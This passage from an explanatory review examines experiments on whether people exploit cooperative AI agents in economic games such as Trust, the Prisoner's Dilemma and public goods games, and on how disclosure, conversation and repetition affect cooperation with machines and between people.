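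The stakes were small, since exploiting a partner in Trust brought an extra 60 cents. It is hard to tell which way this biases the results. Larger sums might produce more exploitation, because being decent would mean giving up more money. But they might also produce less, because someone who would readily take a few cents from a program might hesitate to take a month's income from a company by the same means. The stakes were at least the same for human and machine partners.

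### Why people hold back less

Guilt is the explanation with the most direct evidence. After each game, participants rated six emotions on a scale from 0 to 6. The clearest difference was in Reciprocity, where people who had taken everything from a kind AI felt less guilty than people who had taken everything from a kind human. The later paper *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* pools the people who exploited their partner in Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma. It reports average guilt ratings of 1.5 after exploiting a human and 0.7 after exploiting an AI, both low on the scale.

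De Melo and Gratch (2015), in *People show envy, not guilt, when making decisions with machines*, and de Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2016), in *People Dont Feel Guilty About Exploiting Machines*, had reached the same conclusion before these experiments.

A little arithmetic shows how much of the pattern a loss of guilt could explain. Suppose that every point by which a player ends up ahead of her partner costs her *w* points' worth of discomfort. If the second player in Trust returns the trust, she has 70 points and no discomfort. If she abuses it, she is 100 points ahead, so the result is worth 100 − 100*w* to her. She returns the trust if

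70 ≥ 100 − 100*w*, which means *w* ≥ 0.3.

At the last decision in Reciprocity, splitting the stars is worth two stars to her and not splitting is worth 4 − 4*w*, so she splits only if *w* is at least 0.5. In Stag Hunt, she does best by cooperating with a cooperator even if *w* is zero.

If facing a machine only lowers people's *w*, fewer people should return trust or split the stars when their partner is an AI, and cooperation in Stag Hunt should hold up. Whichever partner they have, fewer people should also split the stars than return the trust. The results matched these predictions. The model is a simple version of the theory that people dislike unequal outcomes, and Karpus and colleagues cautioned that this theory does not fully explain even why humans cooperate with each other.

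In Trust, two thirds of second players exploited the AI but only a quarter exploited the human, and that quarter were presumably the least scrupulous. Yet people who exploited a human reported more guilt than people who exploited an AI, so the true difference in guilt may be larger than the ratings suggest. However, people gave the ratings after they had acted and seen the outcome, so the ratings cannot establish that people hold back because they expect to feel guilty.

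Karpus and colleagues also suggested that people may not see a machine's cooperation as a sacrifice. A human who cooperates has weighed her own interest against the mutual one and given something up. People who think an AI only carries out the objective somebody gave it would see no sacrifice to match. This explanation has some indirect support. In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 146 studies in which machine and human partners performed equally well. They found that people credited the machines with considerably less capacity for intentional action and less responsibility for outcomes. No study in this group has shown that such perceptions cause people to exploit machines, and Karpus and colleagues listed their suggestion as something to test.

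People may have exploited the machines for a more ordinary reason: a program has no use for money, and most participants in the 2021 experiments had no reason to think that anybody else would receive it. Von Schenk and colleagues, among others, have studied whether it matters who receives a machine's earnings. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that, in this research, people are more likely to share with a computer when they know that its payoff determines another human's. This explanation would make much of the exploitation in these games harmless and sensible. It fits less well with the experiments in which the money went to an institution, because exploitation in the Trust game continued there, although it is harder to imagine an unnamed institution missing $1.40 than a person.

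Karpus and colleagues rejected several other explanations, including that people simply like to beat machines. In Stag Hunt, 91% of those who expected the AI to cooperate also cooperated, even though defecting would have put them ahead of it. This is evidence against a strong desire to win, but not against the envy in de Melo and Gratch's title, because someone who only minds falling behind a machine has no reason to defect when cooperation gives both the same payoff.

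Karpus and colleagues also rejected the explanation that people treat machines as an out-group, as they might foreigners or supporters of another team. De Melo, Carnevale and Gratch had studied cooperation with computers in these terms in *Social Categorization and Cooperation between Humans and Computers*, and in the first of their four experiments people gave more money to a human than to a computer. Karpus and colleagues objected that, in earlier research with the same kinds of games, people cooperated less with out-groups because they expected less cooperation from them, whereas their own participants expected as much cooperation from the AI as from a human. This argument works if out-group bias always shows up in expectations, but people could also care less about outsiders while expecting the same behaviour from them. The researchers also ruled out that people deliberate more with an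 AI and act more on intuition with a human.

### Japan

The same group later repeated Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma with 600 people in Japan, translating the instructions and adjusting the payments. They had predicted that algorithm exploitation would appear there too, though possibly more weakly. In Trust, 66% of second players returned a human's trust and 56% returned an AI's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, 41% cooperated with a human and 42% with an AI. Neither difference was statistically significant.

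The data can't support the claim in the paper's abstract that the phenomenon is absent in Japan. Among second players in Trust and people who had predicted cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 69% cooperated with a human and 61% with an AI. The researchers calculated that their study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of that size. They did establish, at least for Trust, that the gap between human and AI partners was smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries could have been due to chance.

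Japanese participants who exploited an AI also reported more guilt, averaging 2.5 compared with 0.7 among Americans, and they felt about as guilty towards an AI as towards a human. The researchers mention another study in which people in Japan were more likely than Americans to believe that robots can experience emotions. They also suggest that Japanese participants may worry more about their reputation, or may more readily imagine a human who benefits from the AI's earnings. All of these would fit the guilt explanation, but this is a comparison of only two countries, which differ in many other ways.

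At the Japanese return rate, trusting people is worthwhile for an AI, since it would earn about 39 points on average (56% of 70). But 44% of the people it trusted still took everything, which supports the second premise even though the researchers found no significant algorithm exploitation in Japan.

### Britain and Spain

Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025), in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, had 402 people in the United Kingdom play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas with partners labelled as human or AI, and as female, male, non-binary or not identifying with a gender. Participants cooperated with humans 50.7% of the time and with AI partners 47.8% of the time, but the difference was not significant. Their reasons for defecting differed, however. When they defected against a human, they had predicted that their partner would cooperate in 30% of cases, compared with 41% when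 they defected against an AI.

These percentages imply that, out of all choices, exploitation rose from about 15% with humans to about 21% with AI partners, while defection by people who expected defection fell from about 35% to 31%. The two changes partly cancelled out, so a researcher who recorded only whether people cooperated would have seen almost no difference. But if people simply expect more cooperation from machines, they have more opportunities to exploit it, so exploitation can make up a larger share of choices without anyone becoming less scrupulous.

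A partner's gender label affected cooperation more than whether the partner was human or AI. Participants cooperated most with female-labelled partners and least with male-labelled ones. Among partners with the same gender label, cooperation differed significantly between humans and AI only for the female label (62% with humans, 55% with AI). Participants exploited female-labelled AI most often. Men cooperated less with AI than with humans (43% against 48%), mainly because they exploited it more. Women treated the two almost alike. Bazazi and colleagues suggested that the labels made the AI seem more human, which might explain the small overall gap between humans and AI, but they had no unlabelled AI for comparison.

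*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports stronger evidence of mistrust. An early version of ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of real participants, who received the resulting money. The main experiment had 2,905 participants from the United Kingdom. When they knew that ChatGPT was deciding for the other person, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 56% to 49%. Cooperation also fell from 76% to 70% in Stag Hunt, a game in which someone who expects the other player to cooperate gains nothing by defecting.

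Their Coordination Game supports the same conclusion. Two players each pick one of five planets and earn more if they pick the same one, so neither can gain by exploiting the other. Even so, the share of participants making the most popular choice fell from 69% to 60% when ChatGPT was the partner. Participants also rated the AI as less trustworthy and cooperative than humans. Dvorak and colleagues considered a general lack of trust the most natural explanation, but said they could not identify the mechanism. The mistrust was partly mistaken, since ChatGPT always cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt. But people were right to be wary in the study's version of Trust, where ChatGPT often kept the money when others trusted it.

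Exploitation may still have played a part. Participants also decided how much to return if the other side trusted them, out of a maximum of 6 units, and they returned 2.35 on average to ChatGPT and 2.55 to a human. Doubt about whether the partner would cooperate cannot explain that difference, because the decision applied only if the partner had cooperated. But the difference is small compared with the fall from 75% to 34% in the American experiment. Knowing that a real person would receive the money may have helped keep it small. The design may also have affected expectations, because each participant chose once for a human partner and once for ChatGPT, which encourages people to look for a reason to treat them differently. In the 2021 experiments, each participant faced only one kind of partner.

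Zhou and colleagues' review suggests that the gap depends on what people are asked to do. They measured differences in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. People were 0.65 less generous towards machines than towards humans, for example sharing less when they alone decided how to divide money. Their moral engagement, which includes guilt, was 0.38 lower. But the difference in strategic choices in economic games was only 0.09 and not significant, and the difference in trusting behaviour was practically zero. In many of the choices in economic games, such as the first player's in Trust, people can't exploit their partner, so averaging over all choices could hide a gap in the choices where they can.

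In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can gain by exploiting a cooperative partner, but even there people do not always cooperate less with a machine than with a human stranger. Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, ran a laboratory experiment at the Universitat Jaume I in Spain with an artificial agent that acted on behalf of a human. In one-shot games, participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with another person. When they played a fixed number of rounds, they cooperated less with the agent than with a person and were more likely to defect against it while expecting it to cooperate, even though it was acting for a human.

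## What repetition, conversation and language models change

The AI agents that Karpus and colleagues used met each person only once and could not talk, which may have made them easy to exploit. An agent that meets the same person again can withdraw its cooperation, and one that can talk can warn the person that it will. Researchers were already building such agents before 2021, and language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made talking to a machine ordinary. In some experiments with such agents, people treated the machine as well as they treated each other, but in others they treated it worse, even when it was friendly and kept every promise.

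### Algorithms that could signal

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018), in *Cooperating with machines*, looked for an algorithm that could establish cooperation with people, and with other programs, over many rounds. They compared 25 existing algorithms, and one called S++ was the most consistent. S++ has a set of ready-made strategies and an aspiration level, α, which is the average payoff per round that it treats as achievable. It considers only strategies that might reach that level, follows one of them for *m* rounds, and then resets the level to

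λᵐα + (1 − λᵐ)*R*,

where *R* is the average payoff it has just received, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the level moves. If λᵐ is 0.9, an S++ that aimed for 3 points a round and received 1 will next aim for 2.8.

S++ pursues its own payoff, so it is not benevolent. It cooperates with partners who cooperate in return and exploits weaker ones. When Crandall and colleagues paired it with people in four repeated games, both sides cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds. Pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

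The researchers then built a new version of the algorithm, S#, that could send and respond to cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't affect the payoffs. S# picked its messages from a fixed list of phrases to match its planned moves. In the last of three studies, 66 volunteers played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a third game with each other or with S#. Allowing messages doubled the share of rounds in which both players cooperated, whether people played with each other or with S#. According to *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, S# often fails to establish cooperation with people when it cannot send messages, although it does much better with machines like itself.

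People were less dependable partners than S#. Once both sides were cooperating steadily, S# rarely stopped, and it usually did what it had said it would do. Many of the people did stop, which nearly always lost them points, and a sizeable share broke their word. A low opinion of machines can't explain these lapses, because the computer interface hid who the partner was and many participants could not tell S# from a person.

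### What disclosure does

In 2019, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, tested what happens when people know that their partner is a machine. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, without messages, against either the bot S++ or another person. They told about half of the participants the truth about their partner and misled the rest, so some played a bot they believed was human and others played a human they believed was a bot. This separates the effect of the machine's behaviour from the effect of its label.

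People cooperated slightly more with S++ than with each other, 46% against 41%, because cooperation between humans declined over the game while S++ kept its partners' cooperation steady. Through all 50 rounds, people cooperated less with a partner they were told was a bot, whether or not it was one. Disclosing that S++ was a bot lowered cooperation with it by about ten percentage points, to below the level between humans. S++ caught up only after many rounds, because cooperation between humans had by then fallen so far.

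The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, whatever the partner had done before. People were less likely to return cooperation they had just received from a supposed bot, which looks like exploitation. They were also less likely to give a supposed bot another chance after it defected, which looks more like mistrust. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did not ask participants what they expected, so we cannot tell from their data how much each motive contributed.

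Defecting doesn't seem to have earned people more, whatever their motive. S++ forgave occasional lapses but punished prolonged defection, and people who cooperated more with it also earned more (correlation 0.58). Neither fifty rounds of experience nor advice removed the gap. Another 190 participants read that, according to the data, people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but they behaved much as if they had never read this.

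Disclosure also affected the bot's aspiration level, which began at 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation. The level fell as the bot interacted with people, and fell further when they knew it was a bot. A lower level makes S++ less likely to try for mutual cooperation. S++ had already behaved roughly as Karpus and colleagues later feared learning machines might.

### A machine that sometimes breaks its word

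S++ played for its own benefit, so how people treated it is little evidence of how they would treat benevolent machines. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with different aims. All ran on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, and could hold a conversation. The researchers prompted some agents to be selfish and some to be cooperative, which meant seeking the best joint result. They prompted others to be fair, balancing their own interest against the common one with a slight preference for their own. The prompts didn't specify which choice to make or whether to keep promises.

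The 1,152 participants were students in three Chinese cities. Each played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, knowing that their partner changed every round. Before each choice, the two players exchanged messages twice. One group of participants knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines", while another knew only that a partner might be either.

People who knew cooperated with the fair agent about as often as with another human. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with the cooperative agent (*d* = −0.52) and nearly a whole standard deviation less with the selfish one.

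Mistrust is a poor explanation for how people treated the cooperative agent, which almost always cooperated and kept its promises. Participants rated it as more trustworthy, more likeable and fairer than participants in the human pairs rated each other, and they found its messages clearer and more courteous than the fair agent's. Wang and colleagues also paid participants to estimate how often other people in the same position had cooperated. Those who had played with the cooperative agent were split between expecting others to return its generosity and expecting them to exploit it. Of the agents in these experiments, this one comes closest to Deroy's unconditional cooperator, and the results were much as she predicted.

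People agreed to cooperate with the fair agent more often than with other humans, but they also broke those agreements more often. The two differences probably offset each other in the overall cooperation rate. Although the fair agent succeeded in getting people to cooperate, they seem to have taken promises to it slightly less seriously than promises to humans.

Wang and colleagues also looked at how cooperation varied with the agents' honesty. If *x* is the share of its promises that an agent broke, people's cooperation in their statistical model rises and falls with

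2.87*x* − 9.65*x*² + 5.96*x*³.

With *x* measured from 0 to 1, this expression is zero for an agent that never breaks a promise. It peaks when *x* is about 0.18, so people cooperated most with agents that broke a little under one promise in five. It is lowest when *x* is about 0.90. The rise to the peak is only about a fifth as large as the drop that follows.

The results are not enough to conclude that a machine should lie now and then, because the researchers chose the personas but did not control how often each agent broke its promises. Cooperative agents sit at the left end of the curve, selfish agents towards the right and fair agents in between, so the curve largely repeats the comparison between the three personas. Anything else that set the fair agent apart, such as the way it argued for a deal, could produce the same hump. The agents also read their partner's messages before choosing,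 and fair agents broke agreements mainly to avoid a risk or an unequal result, so a broken promise may have been partly a response to the person. A better test would make one persona break promises at randomly chosen rates. Wang and colleagues describe their findings as correlational.

The paper's explanation is that the fair agent behaved most like a person who practises strong reciprocity, which is conditional cooperation even at a cost to oneself. Selfish calculation can't account for the agent's success, because participants had a new partner in every round and earned more by defecting whatever the agent did. But each participant met only one type of agent, and those who met the cooperative type could learn within ten rounds that it never defected.

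The main results were unchanged when people were told only that their partner might be a human or a machine, and the cooperative agent still did worse than a human partner. Many people may have guessed which they had, since few humans cooperate so consistently. Even so, the result suggests that some of the machine penalty is a response to how machines behave, and that people might treat a human who never defected in much the same way.

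### One conversation before the game

The agents that Wang and colleagues built could not punish anyone later for a defection, because participants expected never to meet the same partner again. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) combined conversation with repeated play. Their 234 participants, at laboratories in Lancaster and Birmingham, each played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games. After every round there was an 80% chance of another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. In three of the four treatments the partner was GPT-5.2, a much later OpenAI model, and the instructions identified it as an AI chatbot. The model kept no memory from one game to the next.

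| Partner and conversation | Rounds in which people cooperated |
|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 49% |
| AI, one chat before each game | 84% |
| AI, a chat before every round | 85% |
| Another person, a chat before every round | 76% |

With a chat before every round, there was no sign of a machine penalty. People cooperated about 8 points more with the AI than with each other, though the difference was borderline statistically significant and shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

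The payoffs gave even selfish people a reason to cooperate. A player earned 37 points by defecting against a cooperator, 30 when both cooperated, 17 when both defected and nothing by cooperating with a defector. The threshold for a partner that never forgives is therefore

δ ≥ (37 − 30)/(37 − 17) = 7/20 = 0.35,

and the actual chance of another round was 0.8. Against such a partner, a player could expect 150 points from cooperating and 105 from defecting. A more forgiving partner might play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. A player could try to exploit that by alternating between defection and cooperation, but she would earn only about 103 points.

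Yet without chat people cooperated in barely half of the rounds, although the AI began nearly every game by cooperating. The incentive works only on people who believe in it. Suppose a player thinks that the AI will cooperate whatever she does with probability *u*, and that otherwise it will stop for good after her first defection. Cooperating earns her 150 points in both cases. Defecting throughout earns 185 against the unconditional cooperator and 105 against the other, so cooperating is at least as good only if

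150 ≥ 185*u* + 105(1 − *u*), which means *u* ≤ 45/80 ≈ 0.56.

A selfish player who is more than 56% sure that the AI is a pushover should therefore defect. If she instead suspects that the AI always defects, she should cooperate only if she thinks there is at least a 27% chance that it is a conditional cooperator.

An AI that promises to cooperate for as long as its partner does, and to retaliate otherwise, answers both doubts. Nearly all the rules GPT-5.2 stated were of this kind. Anwar and Georgalos think that chat worked by helping the two sides settle on cooperation, but they did not ask participants what they expected, so they cannot say which doubt chat removed. Experience had some of the same effect, but more slowly. Without chat, both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three.

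The AI largely kept to its rule. Its choices fitted tit-for-tat best in every treatment, although after a single chat permanent retaliation fitted almost as often. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 99.6% of cases without chat, 82% after one chat and 95% with a chat before every round. People still tried to take advantage of the AI, but far less often when they could talk. Cooperation broke down in 64% of games without chat and in roughly 30% with it.

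When people could chat before every round, unconditional cooperation was the strategy that fitted the most people facing the AI (40%, compared with 15% of those facing a human). With human partners, the most common was tit-for-tat. Anwar and Georgalos warn against reading too much into this apparent generosity towards the AI. The two strategies differ only after somebody has defected, and fewer than one in six rounds with the AI came after a defection. Many people who seemed to cooperate unconditionally may never have had a reason to retaliate.

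The researchers also conclude that participants kept their promises but carried out only about half of their threats. That conclusion counts what the AI wrote together with what people wrote. When there was a chat before every round, about 560 chat contributions contained a threat, and people wrote only about 14 of them, so most of the empty threats came from the AI. Most people did not take advantage of the AI's leniency, although they could have profited from it.

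The experiment did not include humans playing each other without chat, so it cannot show whether there was a machine penalty without chat that conversation then removed. Also, the participants who had no chat and those who had a human partner played in Birmingham, while the others played in Lancaster. Anwar and Georgalos consider the two student populations comparable. The difference in laboratory is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, but it could easily explain one of 8.

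### Machines in groups

Many encounters with machines involve several people. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, put three people and one bot into a public goods game. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four. A player got back only 0.375 of each token she put in, so she earned the most by keeping everything, but if all four gave everything, each would end the round with 150 tokens.

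The bot contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's average from the previous round. The researchers told some groups that it was an AI and others that it was a human. The label made almost no difference among the 236 people in the final sample. Average contributions differed by 0.4 tokens, and the margin of error excludes a gap of more than about 4 tokens, though the equivalence test was not preregistered. Almost a fifth of the participants doubted what they were told about their group, but excluding them did not change the result. People gave more when the others had given more in the previous round, whether or not they had been told that one of the others was an AI.

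The bot's strategy hardly mattered either, because players saw only the group's total and could not know that one member was giving everything or nothing. Mutzner and colleagues say their finding probably holds only when players lack this information. Players also could not hold back tokens to profit from the machine without taking from two other people. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), which found a machine penalty in groups where people believed that all their partners were machines.

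### What people expect of a language model

People may expect something different from a language model than from a simple program. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) examined this with a number-guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins £3. Two thirds of the average cannot exceed 67, so a guess above 67 makes no sense. If nobody guesses above 67, a guess above 44 makes no sense either, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. People who expect more reasoning from their opponents should therefore guess lower.

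The 72 students guessed 29 on average against two other students, and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. Three of them chose zero against humans and 11 against the chatbots. Of those 11, six explained that a language model would be able to reason its way to zero. Four said that they expected the models to cooperate, so that everybody would choose the same number and share the prize. (Both chatbots, in versions that are now very old, had in fact guessed 50.)

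The expectation of cooperation in the paper's title is thus based on four people. The lower guesses are also weak evidence, because everyone played against the chatbots after playing against humans and may have learned from practice. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the session in which this version of the human game had come first, the difference in average guesses fell to about 4 and was no longer significant. If people do expect language models to reason well, they could be less inclined to exploit them, since a capable opponent is less likely to leave a defection unpunished.

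### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Did people know it was a machine? | Same partner again? | Could they talk? | How the machine played | People's cooperation, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crandall and colleagues, last study | No | Yes | In some games | Adapted to its partner | Similar, and doubled by talk |
| Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues | Some did | Yes | No | Adapted to its partner | Lower when people knew |
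| Wang and colleagues | Some did | No | Yes | Cooperative, selfish or fair | Similar only for the fair agent |
| Anwar and Georgalos | Yes | Yes | In two of three AI treatments | Mostly tit-for-tat | At least as high with talk |
| Mutzner and colleagues | Some groups heard so | Yes, in a group | No | Gave all, gave nothing or matched | Similar |

Labeling the machine clearly did harm when two players faced each other without communicating. It did none in a group where nobody could identify the machine's contribution, and in the Chinese experiment the agents' behavior mattered whether or not people knew they were machines. The harm from disclosure therefore varies, and the loss of ten percentage points was for one self-interested algorithm that could not explain itself.

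Repetition alone did less to sustain cooperation than the theory of repeated games might suggest. People who were told that S++ was a machine kept cooperating less with it for 50 rounds, and in the Spanish experiment the gap between human and artificial partners appeared only when the game had several rounds. Without chat, people still defected in half of the rounds against GPT-5.2, even though it could retaliate and tended to do so.

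Conversation made the largest difference, but it did not require a language model. A fixed list of phrases was enough for S#. The cooperative GPT-4 agent wrote better messages than the fair one but got less cooperation, so fluency alone was not enough. In experiments by Dvorak and colleagues, people cooperated less with an early ChatGPT that played without talking than with a human. S# and GPT-5.2 both sent messages describing a strategy that gave people something to lose by defecting.

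None of these experiments isolates that last factor. Wang and colleagues varied the machine's strategy but gave people a new partner each time, while Anwar and Georgalos kept the same partner but did not vary its strategy. A test that isolated it would let people talk and play repeatedly with an AI that promises to cooperate whatever happens and keeps that promise. With Anwar and Georgalos's payoffs, a selfish person who believed the promise would expect 185 points from defecting and 150 from cooperating.

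## Who loses when a machine is exploited

At the last move of the Reciprocity game, a person playing with an AI could keep all four stars and earn $2, or split them evenly and earn $1. If she split them, the other dollar went to the AI, which cannot spend it, and as far as most participants in the 2021 experiments knew, nobody else received it.

The third premise, that exploitation leaves other people worse off or shrinks the joint result, faces a serious difficulty. Taking from a machine that feels nothing and owns nothing does not wrong it. On this view, the faint guilt participants reported was about right, and someone who gave up a dollar to be fair to a program only made herself poorer. Karpus and colleagues conceded that exploiting such a machine may often be rational.

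The objection fails if exploiting the machine leaves somebody else worse off. That could be the machine's principal, the other members of a group that depends on everyone's contributions, or the people the exploiter deals with afterwards.

### The machine's principal

Outside the laboratory, nearly every AI agent works for a person or an organisation. If such an agent is the first player in Trust, the exploiter still gains 60 cents, but the person or organisation loses $1.40. Knowing this does not reliably stop people from exploiting the AI. They continued to do so in Trust when its earnings went to an institution, and in the repeated games of the Spanish experiment they exploited an agent acting for a human.

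However, it can be hard to say who loses. Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, imagine a carmaker called Edison whose self-driving cars let other drivers merge when the law doesn't require it. Edison might do this partly to promote its brand. If other drivers take advantage, the passenger loses time, and Edison loses nothing until its customers notice. A principal may also have accepted the loss in advance. A firm that programs its agent to give something away has probably budgeted for the people who take it, and they do the firm no harm.

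### The other members of a group

When someone exploits a machine in a group, other people can lose too, even if we don't count the machine's loss. In the public goods game that Mutzner and colleagues ran with three people and a bot, each token in the pot paid every player 0.375 of a token. If one person keeps a token because she expects the bot to give plenty, she gains 0.625 and each other player loses 0.375. The two other people lose 0.75 in total, more than she gains.

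*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) describes a game played by people and artificial agents together. Six players start with 40 units each and put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account reaches 120, they all keep what they have left. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose it. A player who gives 2 units every round contributes a fair share and keeps 20. A player who gives nothing keeps 40 if the others make up the difference.

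Three of the six players in each mixed group were artificial agents. Earlier participants had programmed them, and the researchers chose only agents from groups that had reached the target. The human players knew that some players were agents, but not which ones.

Eleven of the 16 mixed groups reached the target (69%), compared with eight of the 12 all-human groups (67%). Groups in which every participant acted through an agent did better. Thirteen of 15 succeeded when people picked a ready-made agent, and seven of eight when they programmed their own. Agents that had done well among themselves therefore made no visible improvement when humans made up half the group. But there were few groups, and one more success would have raised the all-human figure to 75%.

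*The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos et al., 2024) reports that people earned more on average in the mixed groups than in the all-human groups. Since the mixed groups succeeded about as often, people most likely contributed less and the agents made up the difference. In the successful groups, the agents gave only 8.48% more than the people did. At that rate, in a group that barely reached the target, each person would have contributed about 19.2 units and each agent about 20.8.

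Some of this was probably mistrust rather than exploitation. When asked afterwards who had given more, 12 of the 15 people in failed groups said the humans had, as did 16 of the 33 in successful groups. But the agents had given slightly more, even in the failed groups. The experiment therefore only weakly supports the third premise, because people let the agents give slightly more but their groups failed no more often as a result.

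Terrucha and colleagues used a mathematical model to work out when people would lean on the agents more heavily. In their version, each player decides once whether to contribute a fraction *c* of her money. If too few players contribute, everybody loses everything with probability *r*. Contributing always costs her *c*, and it helps only if her contribution is the one that brings the group up to the required number. A selfish player therefore contributes only if

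(the chance that her contribution is decisive) × *r* > *c*.

If the agents meet the target by themselves, a person's contribution is never decisive and she stops contributing. If they contribute too little, hers is more likely to matter. Terrucha and colleagues found both patterns when the risk was high. The simulated people cooperated far less when the agents were cooperative, so the agents' effort largely replaced theirs, and they cooperated more to compensate when the agents were not. At low risk, the people cooperated about as much as they did without agents, so the agents' effort added to theirs. Adding agents generally made groups more successful only when the risk was low or when the people could not have reached the target alone. Whether replacing human effort is a loss, and whether the principal bears it, depends on who pays for the agents' contributions.

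### Conduct towards other people

Someone who exploits a machine without harming anyone at the time might still treat the next person worse. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (2025), Harrell and Traeger tested whether dealing with a machine changes how people treat each other, using two preregistered experiments with 4,171 adults in the United States.

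Each participant first played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a partner described as either a bot or a human. Every partner was really a program that always cooperated, always defected, chose at random or played tit-for-tat. Because the same programs played under both labels, any difference in participants' behavior between the labels had to come from what they believed. Participants then played ten rounds with a new partner, a real person.

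In the first experiment, people who had played with a supposed bot cooperated less with the new person. The odds ratio was 0.48, so someone who would otherwise have cooperated half the time did so about 32% of the time. Compared with an earlier partner who had chosen at random, one who always cooperated multiplied the odds of later cooperation by 1.86, and one who played tit-for-tat multiplied them by 3.11.

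Multiplying these ratios shows roughly how the two effects combine. The table starts from a person who would cooperate half the time after playing with a supposed human who chose at random.

| How the earlier partner played | Later cooperation if she thought it was human | Later cooperation if she thought it was a bot |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50% | 32% |
| Always cooperated | 65% | 47% |
| Tit-for-tat | 76% | 60% |

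Dealing with a bot thus made people less cooperative towards each other, but a cooperative bot did less damage than an erratic one. This doesn't fit the idea that generous machines spoil people by inviting exploitation, although people did exploit the always-cooperative bot more than they exploited a supposed human who behaved the same way. The effect of the bot label remained after Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how each participant had behaved in the first ten rounds, so it can't simply be a habit of defecting that people picked up by exploiting the bot. The researchers' explanation is that people feel less empathy towards a bot, and that the reduced empathy carries over to the next partner.

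The size of the effect is uncertain. In the first experiment, both people in each new pair had come from the same condition, so two people who had each played with a bot could make each other less cooperative. The second experiment paired people without regard to their earlier partners, and Harrell and Traeger report spillovers in both experiments. In their summary, they credit tit-for-tat bots with promoting cooperation and do not mention bots that always cooperate. They also measured behaviour straight after the encounter, so the effect might fade within the hour or build over years of daily contact.

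Other studies point the same way. *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (2024) reports that effect in two preregistered studies. Harrell and Traeger describe earlier experiments in which people who had dealt with an algorithm that divided money unfairly were then less willing to punish an unfair human. That could matter for norms, which survive partly because bystanders object when someone breaks them.

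Karpus and colleagues worried that if designers disguise machines as humans to get the machines better treatment, people will often be unsure whether they are facing a human or a machine, and may start to treat real humans as they treat machines.

Machines can also affect how people treat each other when no one is exploiting the machines. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023), pairs of people drove small robotic vehicles by remote control over the internet. Each pair played a version of Chicken repeatedly, so the two drivers could take turns giving way. The published data set, *Chicken game with safety assistance* (2023), covers 300 participants. Some drove manually, while others had automatic braking, automatic steering or both, and half of the main treatments let the drivers send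 messages.

Automatic braking made people give way more often, but automatic steering had the opposite effect. According to a summary by Sony CSL, a research laboratory in Japan, automatic steering led people to put their own interest first and completely prevented pairs from settling into a pattern that benefited both drivers. People kept behaving this way after the assistance ended. Being able to send messages did not help, because drivers with automatic steering hardly sent any.

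Shirado and colleagues suggest that braking assistance supports a driver's decisions while steering assistance replaces them. When a driver brakes for someone, that person can return the favour, but if the car steers around the problem, neither driver owes the other anything. *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 240 people, compared physical robot cars with virtual ones. The physical cars encouraged drivers to communicate and return favours, but automatic steering outweighed this benefit.

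The driving experiments show that a habit of reciprocity between people can collapse when a machine removes the need for it, and that the habit does not return immediately. That makes the third reply to the objection more plausible. But no one in those experiments exploited a machine, and no experiment here compares people who have exploited one with similar people who had the chance and did not. For now, the evidence of harm to relations between people concerns contact with machines in general, not exploitation of them.

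### Models of whole populations

No experiment can follow a society for decades while machines spread through it. Researchers who want to know what would happen use evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more become more common. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, built such a model, and the peer-reviewed version is *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (2024) by Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues. In its simplest form it works like this:

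1. A population contains simulated people and AI agents. Each person currently either cooperates or defects.
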